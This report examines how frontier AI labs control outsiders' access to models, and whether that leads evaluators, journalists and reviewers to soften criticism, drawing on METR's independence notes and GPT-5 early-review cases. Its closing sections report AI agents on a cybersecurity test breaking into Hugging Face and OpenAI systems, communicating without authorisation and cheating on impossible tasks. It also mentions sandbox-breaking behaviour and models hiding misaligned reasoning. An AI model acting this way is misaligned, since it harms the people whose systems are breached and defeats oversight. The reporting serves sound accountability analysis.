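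## What do AI labs control that outsiders need?

Meta could limit what academics studied because it held the records and ran the feed. Frontier labs are in a similar position, and they also decide who can use a model before the public does. Outsiders need different things from the labs depending on their work. A reporter may only need to talk for an hour with someone who trained a model, but an evaluator checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon needs access to the model itself, preferably without the safeguards that make it refuse.

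Labs can give outsiders access to raw reasoning text, which is what a model writes while working towards an answer. They often hide or summarise this text for ordinary users. Labs can also grant API credits, which are free or discounted use of their models through a programming interface. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can sometimes substitute for the access labs grant.

| What labs grant | Who needs it | Possible substitutes | How easily a lab can withdraw it |
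|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access | Outside evaluators, government institutes, product reviewers | The public release, if there is one | Very easily, by leaving someone out of the next launch |
| Versions without safeguards | Evaluators and institutes testing for dangerous abilities | Open-weight models from other developers | Very easily, and the lab can cite security |
| Raw reasoning text | Evaluators, academics studying deception | Summaries, open-weight models | Easily, for one person or for everyone |
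| Training records | Academics, evaluators, institutes | Published documents, leaks, court records | Only for future requests, since people remember what they read |
| API credits | Academics, small evaluators | Grants, paying the normal price | Easily, by not renewing them |
| Staff interviews | Journalists, evaluators of safety practices | Former staff, leaks, court records | Very easily, one person at a time |
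| Event invitations | Journalists, reviewers, policy researchers | Recordings, other people's accounts | Very easily, without giving a reason |
| Embargoed briefings | Journalists, reviewers | The public announcement | Very easily, before any launch |

An evaluator who loses access to the version of a model without safeguards may have nothing left to study, whereas a journalist who loses an embargoed briefing can still read the announcement a few hours later with everyone else. Researchers can develop their methods on open-weight models, but testing one company's model doesn't establish what another's can do. Leaks and court records can reveal what a lab's staff knew, but outsiders can't control their timing or contents.

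### How much of a model can an outsider see?

Two evaluators with access to the same model may be able to do very different things with it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. The lab may also show them the model's raw reasoning text or switch off the separate classifier programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability of each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them all of the model's internal activity.

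If a model fails to explain how to break into a computer network, an evaluator with only the public version can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Testing a version without safeguards answers much of that question, and the raw reasoning text may show whether the model held back. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't.

Evaluators also need information about the model. A lab might only list the topics it left out of the training data, or it might let evaluators search the data and read the full reports of its own tests. Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and information into three levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They based the levels on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment comparing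 the same evaluators at each level, so it's unclear how much more evaluators would find at AL3.

Labs also control how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators had about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. A policy researcher at the nonprofit Palisade Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four business days.

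With so little time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. They may miss a serious problem even if they report their findings candidly, much as embedded reporters in Iraq missed deaths in places they couldn't visit. But if evaluators have more time, the lab may keep changing the model and release something quite different from what they tested.

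### The best models go to selected organisations first

Until 2026, outsiders turned down by a lab could usually wait for the public release and pay for access. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it publicly, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company gave it to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it invited about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

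Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on, which makes sense if the aim is to fix flaws before attackers find them. But it also meant that Anthropic had picked most of the people who could confirm or dispute its claims about its Mythos model. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites Anthropic's report that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month. Jim Sherlock, a security executive, told SC Media that everyone else was "still outside the club". Anthropic planned to admit more safety testers later.

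A public version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026). Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic not to supply certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and stopped rolling out its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned it could no longer get access. At least some participants, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, but the criteria for keeping it are unknown. By 27 June, the Commerce Secretary had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos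 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026).

Labs can withhold pre-release access even from a government institute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with labs. In September, Anthropic left AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute from testing one of its models, as Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Reports then emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

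By October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". There is no public evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for critical work, and AISI said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. When governments can also block access, losing it is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be if the lab alone decided.

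OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that the model went first to vetted participants in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme. OpenAI planned to give paying ChatGPT users a version within days that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. In November it introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* directs security teams to apply through Daybreak.

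By then, Anthropic had also settled on an application process. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. At the end of November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams in the United States (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A researcher who wants to check whether Anthropic exaggerates the model's abilities doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

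How well Fable works as a substitute depends on what an outsider wants to study. Someone studying political bias can probably use it and lose little. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic supplies an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. A test of Fable's hacking skills would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

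In the earlier illustration, a substitute worth 8 a year lowered the threshold for publishing criticism from 27 to 5.4. Waiting for the public release used to be roughly that kind of substitute. If the public version blocks exactly what the outsider studies, waiting might be worth only 3 a year. An outsider who lost access would then be worse off by 7 a year, or 63 in total, and the threshold would rise to 18.9.

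Restricted access to a particular model may not last. Anthropic expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly with fewer restrictions. Those releases would help outsiders study what such models can do in general, but wouldn't help them check Anthropic's claims about its own models.

### Is a lab like a press office?

A press office also decides who gets information and when. But if a minister refuses to see a political reporter, the reporter can try the opposition, a civil servant or another ministry. Only Anthropic can supply Mythos, and an evaluator can't find out whether Mythos is safe by testing a competitor's model. This should make evaluators more dependent than most reporters.

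Reporters' access rests mostly on custom, while evaluators often have written agreements. An agreement can reduce an evaluator's dependence on the lab by guaranteeing a certain amount of time and a right to publish, or increase it by letting the lab remove findings. An agreement about one model gives no right of access to the next unless the terms include it. SecureBio's lost day suggests that agreed terms can go unmet even during a single evaluation.

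Labs also have better reasons for secrecy than most press offices. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a safeguard could help an attacker, and evaluators who work with several labs may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised visits. But the risks still make outsiders more dependent on labs, because an outsider who loses access on security grounds can rarely tell whether that was the true reason.

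Other people can sometimes rerun an evaluator's test, which they can't do with a reporter's private interview. If an evaluator finds a model harmless and another group gets alarming results from the public version a month later, the first evaluator's reputation suffers. This makes going easy on the lab riskier, which should weaken the evaluator's dependence. The protection is smaller when a lab restricts a model, because only others with access can check the result. It also fades as labs update their models, since a later version may behave differently even if the first evaluation was sound.

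Labs also need outsiders, because they use outside evaluations to persuade governments and customers that a model is safe enough to release. Praise from an evaluator who never criticises anyone does little to persuade them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. A lab that dropped several of them would struggle to replace them, which should weaken each evaluator's dependence on the lab.

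Evaluators depend on labs more than labs depend on them, though. A lab needs some credible evaluators but can choose among them, while anyone studying Astra has to go through OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". "All" is probably too strong, since labs keep inviting evaluators they could mostly ignore. But an evaluator with equal power probably wouldn't have accepted only four days with Astra.

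### Dependence on access and dependence on money

One way to separate these is to ask whether cash with no conditions would end the dependence. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, a test with 1,000 tasks, each using 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, would cost $6,000 to run once and $60,000 to run ten times. An academic who relies on credits for this depends on the lab for money, which a grant could replace. But SecureBio would still have had only four days even if a foundation had paid all its bills.

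Credits can make outsiders depend on a lab for both money and access. They are a discount on a model already on sale, but free use of an unreleased model also includes access that nobody can buy. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has disclosed that free computing and its work with nonpublic models both give it reasons to stay on good terms with labs.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who decides what an evaluation tests from who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, and credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The difference is one of degree, since a foundation can also decline to renew a grant.

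Adan and colleagues applied this to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the definition of independence used, which requires that evaluators can continue their work without risk to their infrastructure. The result describes how exposed evaluators are, but doesn't show whether they changed their findings.

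### Do developers control the whole process?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs hold most of the information an evaluation needs, so they can influence what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Independent evaluation then relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The paper quotes a warning that an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Kalkar, Chowdhury and their two colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the question. Their argument is strongest on selection and timing, and weaker on publication and interpretation, because some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites.

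The reply is that outsiders would know less without voluntary access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who wait for the commercial version face safeguards that hide what the model can do, and usage limits that may leave them with too few results. These evaluators also can't find a dangerous ability until the public already has it. What labs choose to publish wouldn't fill the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry.

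Both arguments can be right, because they compare voluntary access with different things. Four days with Astra is much better than none, but much worse than 20 days on terms set by the evaluator. Bommasani and colleagues propose legal protection for outside evaluators, which suggests that outsiders have options besides a lab's terms and no access. The value of a favourable evaluation depends on the access the evaluator had. Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but readers can learn little from those names without knowing what the testers could see and for how long.

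## Have journalists and commentators softened what they say about AI labs?

In 2019, OpenAI let the journalist Karen Hao spend three days inside the company to write its first profile, which MIT Technology Review published in 2020. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), Hao says OpenAI professed openness but was highly secretive, and claimed to have no commercial intent although Microsoft had just invested $1 billion in it. She says the company was deeply unhappy with the profile and refused to talk to her for three years. If her account is right, the refusal was retaliation, although OpenAI may have thought the profile unfair.

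Hao later wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, with little help from the company. Deck (2025) reports in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that the company's communications team withdrew an invitation for Hao to interview employees at its headquarters. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees anyway, and drew on company memos and Slack messages. The book describes the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. It also covers people whose access to reporters OpenAI's press office didn't control, such as Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan contractor who helped train OpenAI's content filters. He reviewed 15,000 pieces of text a month, much of it describing sexual violence, for less than $13 a day.

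Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book. By her count, there were only three books about Altman. Just before hers was published, she said, he posted that people should read the two he had taken part in.

Losing official access didn't stop Hao from reporting on OpenAI in detail. She could turn instead to the company's many former employees and to some current ones who were willing to talk. A reporter who needs an answer the same day can't replace a press office with 90 interviews. Access had also helped Hao earlier, since her main criticism in 2020 came from comparing OpenAI's public values with what she saw inside the company.

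It's harder to know whether other reporters became gentler after hearing what happened to her. Westphal's surveys suggest that news of such cut-offs has only a small average effect on business journalists, and nobody seems to have surveyed AI reporters on this.

### The people who had GPT-5 early

Labs can also influence reviewers by choosing who gets a new model before its release. One of the people OpenAI chose for early access to GPT-5, which launched on 7 August 2025, has described the terms.

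A couple of weeks before launching GPT-5, OpenAI invited Simon Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about AI, to its headquarters with four other developers: Theo Browne, Claire Vo, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. Willison had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a video release. OpenAI then asked the five to spend a couple of hours trying the new models in front of a professional camera crew, and Willison says this time was paid. In exchange for appearing in the launch video, he got to use GPT-5 for two weeks before the public could.

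On launch day, Willison called GPT-5 "my new favorite model". He added that it was not a dramatic departure from earlier models, though it rarely made mistakes and was occasionally impressive. The economist Tyler Cowen, who also had early access and said so in his review, was more enthusiastic. The blogger Zvi quotes him in *GPT-5s Are Alive* as "a big fan" who found GPT-5 much better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the topics that interested him. According to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, the handful of early reviewers were all pleased, but none quite said that the model had completely changed how they worked.

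The wider response to GPT-5 was less enthusiastic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) covers the first 24 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* contrasts early testers' rave reviews with an "underwhelming" general response. It notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on several coding benchmarks, and well below xAI's Grok 4 on a test of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

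Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* recounts that Browne, who makes videos about AI, loved GPT-5, but many other people hated it and some of them called him a shill. He then defended his verdict in a second video. Birchtree describes it as "basically an apology video that isn't really an apology", because the GPT-5 that OpenAI released was not the same as the one he had tested. If that is true, Browne may have given an honest opinion of a product that his viewers couldn't use.

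### Did early access cause the praise?

Some evidence supports Browne's explanation. GPT-5 used a router, a component that chooses which of several models answers each request. Zvi reports that the router was broken at launch and that users also faced severe temporary limits. A user whose difficult question went to a weaker model would reasonably have had a lower opinion of GPT-5 than a reviewer who never ran into that fault.

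The early reviewers also weren't typical users. The five people in the video were all developers, and OpenAI was promoting GPT-5 partly as a better model for coding. Many of the complaints came from people who missed GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT and soon restored for paying accounts. A developer testing GPT-5 on code would have had little reason to notice what those people missed. This difference could have produced a gap between the early reviewers' opinions and the public's even if every reviewer was candid.

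Willison and Browne went to the same event, but Willison wrote a measured review while Browne, according to Birchtree, was far too confident. Access can't fully explain that difference. Willison's view that GPT-5 was no dramatic departure was close to that of Transformer's author, who had called it a "surprisingly incremental release".

The public's first reaction isn't a reliable standard for judging the early reviewers either. A day after the launch, Transformer's author decided that this initial verdict had been too hasty, because GPT-5 was still keeping up with the trend of rapid improvement without the huge increase in computing power behind earlier leaps. At least one sceptic was therefore becoming more favourable while Browne was having to qualify his verdict.

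Browne's case also shows that reviewers depend on their audiences. A video maker may lose more if viewers think he is a shill than if he misses the next preview. That risk should discourage exaggerated praise when viewers can try the product themselves, as they could with GPT-5 within hours. It is a much weaker deterrent for a restricted model like Claude Mythos Preview.

None of this rules out access journalism, but nobody has identified a criticism that Browne, Cowen or Willison held back.

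Even so, early access gave OpenAI considerable influence over the first day's discussion. Only people it had chosen could publish a review that day based on two weeks of use. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that launch day is the worst day to review a model because reviewers don't yet know enough about it. Reviewers without early access therefore had to choose between publishing a hasty judgment and waiting until many readers had lost interest.

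### What reviewers disclose

Willison's disclosures are unusually specific. For GPT-5, he named the other four guests, said he had been paid for his time and described what he had signed. In September 2025, he wrote about another product after a preview at Microsoft's offices in Seattle, and said that the company hadn't paid for his time but had covered his flight, hotel and some dinners. In his review of GPT-5, Cowen said only that he had had early access.

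The extra detail is useful because the benefits create different incentives. A flight is worth the same whatever the reviewer writes later, but early access is worth more to someone who expects to be invited again. A guest list also lets people compare what the guests published with what others published.

However, knowing that Willison had early access doesn't tell readers how much to discount his praise. Discounting it heavily could be a mistake, since he probably learned more about GPT-5 in two weeks of daily use than his critics did in an afternoon. Disclosure also doesn't address the selection of reviewers, because people who weren't invited have nothing to disclose.

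### Who gets quoted in AI news

Most AI coverage isn't written by people with early access, so researchers have looked at larger samples of news. In 2018, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. Nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The study came four years before ChatGPT, when most newspapers had few reporters who specialised in AI.

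In *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat later found a similar imbalance in the *New York Times*. In the newspaper's AI coverage, 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry and 6 percent in civil society organisations. The newspaper also tended to present people from the industry as "experts" and academics as "outside experts". Like Sigal's count of official sources, these figures measure who appears in the coverage, not whether it was favourable.

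Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, linked the tone of 208 articles about AI to the sources they cited. The articles appeared in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited were invested in the product under discussion. University researchers describing systems they had built themselves counted as invested.

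| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These differences are large, but the choice of sources may not have caused them. A reporter writing about a new tool for reading X-rays will tend to call the people who made it, while one writing about police surveillance will tend to call its opponents. The subject would then determine both the sources and the tone. The newspaper matters too, since 58 percent of the *Journal*'s articles mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 29 percent of the *Post*'s.

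Reporters could also be critical without quoting a critic. Of the *New York Times* articles that cited only invested people, 38 percent still emphasised costs, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. In the *Journal* the figure was 7 percent. Both newspapers could presumably interview the same sorts of people, so the gap probably reflects their editorial habits more than their access.

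The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study that found more critical coverage than researchers had assumed. The study covered the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. In all three newspapers, grand predictions about AI were rare, and complaints that it had fallen short of expectations were more common.

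More recent studies address different questions. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analysed the sources and themes in *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* coverage, and found that the newspapers most often discussed effects on society and the economy. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, coded 498 Danish articles from 2025 about companies and AI. They rated 47 percent positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative, and found that trade publications were more positive than national news media. But they judged tone only from headlines and subheadings, and didn't count sources. Most of these articles were about ordinary companies using AI, so a positive headline might be about a Danish manufacturer rather than a frontier lab.

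### Money from labs and from their critics

Some news organisations also take money from labs, which gives them a separate reason to go easy on the labs. Axios announced a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI pays the start-up costs of 13 local newsletters and gives Axios staff free credits for its tools, and Axios lets OpenAI train models on its free published stories. CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reports that the companies won't disclose the amount or whether Axios gave up the right to sue. The contract is "silent" on editorial independence, which Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, says both sides took for granted. Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI.

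Axios has still continued to report allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides, and its reporters have covered local fights over data centres in some of the cities where OpenAI helped fund its reporting. This is evidence against a general ban on criticism, though Axios could still be treating particular stories more gently. In The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis calls OpenAI's payments to publishers "pure lobbying" to prevent more copyright lawsuits. If he is right, the payments are mainly meant to discourage publishers from suing, and they might succeed even if reporters don't change their coverage.

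Critics of AI companies fund journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months, and has supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained to NBC News after a Tarbell fellow wrote about the company's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. One of those nonprofits was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and partly funds Tarbell. OpenAI objected to the funding, and Tani mentions no factual error in NBC's article. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

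Tarbell says that it never directs coverage and that fellows answer to editors at the newsrooms where they work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company also said that those companies' editors supervise the fellows. Tani adds that fellows have written some positive stories about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Tarbell's defence is reasonable for individual articles, but editors choose among the stories that reporters bring them. A funder that pays for more reporters interested in AI's dangers will probably get more stories about them, even if it never sees a draft. OpenAI gets a similar benefit if it chooses reviewers who already like its products.

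### How to measure the effect of access

None of these studies isolates the effect of access on AI coverage. The content analyses record whom an article quotes or how positive it sounds, but not whether its author had early access to a model, had lost access to a lab or was hoping for an invitation.

A better study could follow the same reviewers through many launches and record who had each model in advance. Suppose reviewers with early access to OpenAI's models give them an average of 8 out of 10 and give a competitor's models 6, while reviewers without early access give 7 and 6. The extra point might mean that access made the first group kinder, or that OpenAI invited people who already liked its products. If reviewers keep giving the extra point after the invitations stop, their existing preference is the better explanation. If their scores for OpenAI fall to 7 and those for the competitor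 stay at 6, access is more likely to be responsible, although resentment at being dropped could have the same effect.

The researchers would also need to check who was right, since people who use a model for longer may have good reasons to like it more. They could ask every reviewer for specific predictions, such as how often the model will complete a certain kind of coding task, and test those predictions on the public version a few months later.

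A lab could improve the comparison by choosing early reviewers at random from a list of qualified applicants. This would remove the selection effect, but it could hide self-censorship. Applicants who weren't chosen would still want early access next time, so both groups might hold back the same criticisms. The study would also need reviewers who never accept early access. Since they may be harsher about everything, it would need to compare them with the applicants on models from several labs.

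## Have outside evaluators softened their reports?

METR tests AI models before their release and tells readers what it agreed to in exchange for access. Between August 2025 and June 2026, it attached a "note on independence" to its reports on three OpenAI models. Readers can use these notes to compare what OpenAI could do to a report with what METR says OpenAI did.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, describes the usual terms. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. In a footnote, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential technical details but would not decide METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But it also said OpenAI would have had a legal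 right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and for that reason it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has nearly the same note. METR had called the November evaluation a "pilot" and dropped that word in June, but OpenAI still had the right to block conclusions, and the understanding about how it would use that right was still informal.

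METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 also had such a note, and METR redacted some of the text. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. They covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

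The most important item on that list is the checklist, a set of questions to OpenAI about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Readers therefore got METR's conclusion without the exact wording of some of the evidence behind it.

By November, METR was publishing a table that summarised OpenAI's assurances, such as that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it had not verified them. For one assumption, about how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, METR disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information, so readers had to trust METR's account of information that METR itself had to take on trust.

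METR has accepted similar conditions for narrower work. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. OpenAI again had to approve the published text, and OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope. METR made 17 recommendations. The same month, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR commented publicly on what Anthropic had redacted and judged the redactions justified on balance.

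### What METR's assurance covers

METR's statement about tone covers only changes it made because of OpenAI's review. Self-censorship happens earlier, during drafting. A researcher who softened a sentence before sending it to OpenAI could truthfully say that the review had changed nothing. There is no sign that anyone at METR did this in the three reports, but the notes can't rule it out.

METR can still freely publish any part of an evaluation that depends only on what is now public, so OpenAI can't permanently suppress a result that METR could get from the released model. OpenAI's right to block publication matters most for findings based on its private answers, unreleased model versions or hidden reasoning text, because METR has no substitute for them.

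### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote the resulting 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

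OpenAI first invited the evaluators to its offices, the only place they could study the agents' logs, for two days. After they raised questions about the data and reported gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total across the three visits. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The evaluators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

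The extra visits changed what the evaluators found. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express), Cotra says their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

OpenAI also limited what the researchers could investigate. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from its last week. These dates excluded unauthorised communication between agents during training, which had begun in May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Within that period, the researchers could answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned.

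METR had publicly asked for more than its terms with OpenAI covered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR proposal, published on 28 July, that investigators should find out what motives drove an AI system's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The terms METR agreed with OpenAI the next day left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident.

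One of the seven questions, added by OpenAI, was whether the nature of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was largely yes. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Because training was out of scope, though, the report could explain how the test had contributed but not how OpenAI's training had. Meta's academic partners faced a similar limit on their questions.

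### Credits, quotations and edits

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free API credits and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. The team used them to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. Because the team spent the credits on the investigation, they were more like a loan of equipment than a fee.

METR depended on OpenAI for access as well as money in this case. A foundation could have paid a $400,000 bill, but it probably couldn't have arranged everything that came with the credits. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off safeguards that were interfering with the analysis. METR still couldn't query the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut that model down and restricted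 it even from its own researchers.

Relying on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created another problem. The model had supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so they warned that some of their anecdotes might be too charitable. This leniency was towards the agents, not OpenAI, and had nothing to do with fear of losing access. Still, an investigator who has to use a source's tools may pick up errors from them that a promise of editorial independence would not prevent.

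OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some counts of technical events and some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

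According to a summary on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can see where many of the gaps are, unlike in the earlier example of ten findings, but they have to take the researchers' word for how much the gaps matter.

OpenAI gave feedback on more than confidential details. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they corrected the report in response and made "edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR had said in June that OpenAI's review led to no changes in tone, but two months later it said that OpenAI's feedback had led to some.

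OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the visitors did, so a change in tone might have corrected an exaggeration, but it might also have made a serious failure sound routine. Someone would have to compare the drafts to find out, and neither side has published them.

### What footnote 5 admits

In footnote 5, attached to their sentence about these edits, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They also did not want to discourage companies from volunteering information about serious incidents, and they knew that their report might make AI developers less willing to invite outside researchers in future. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope.

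In the evidence on AI labs, this is the clearest published admission that concern about future access influenced an outsider's report. The surveys of business journalists gave only indirect evidence of self-censorship, but here the people who made the choices describe the pressure themselves.

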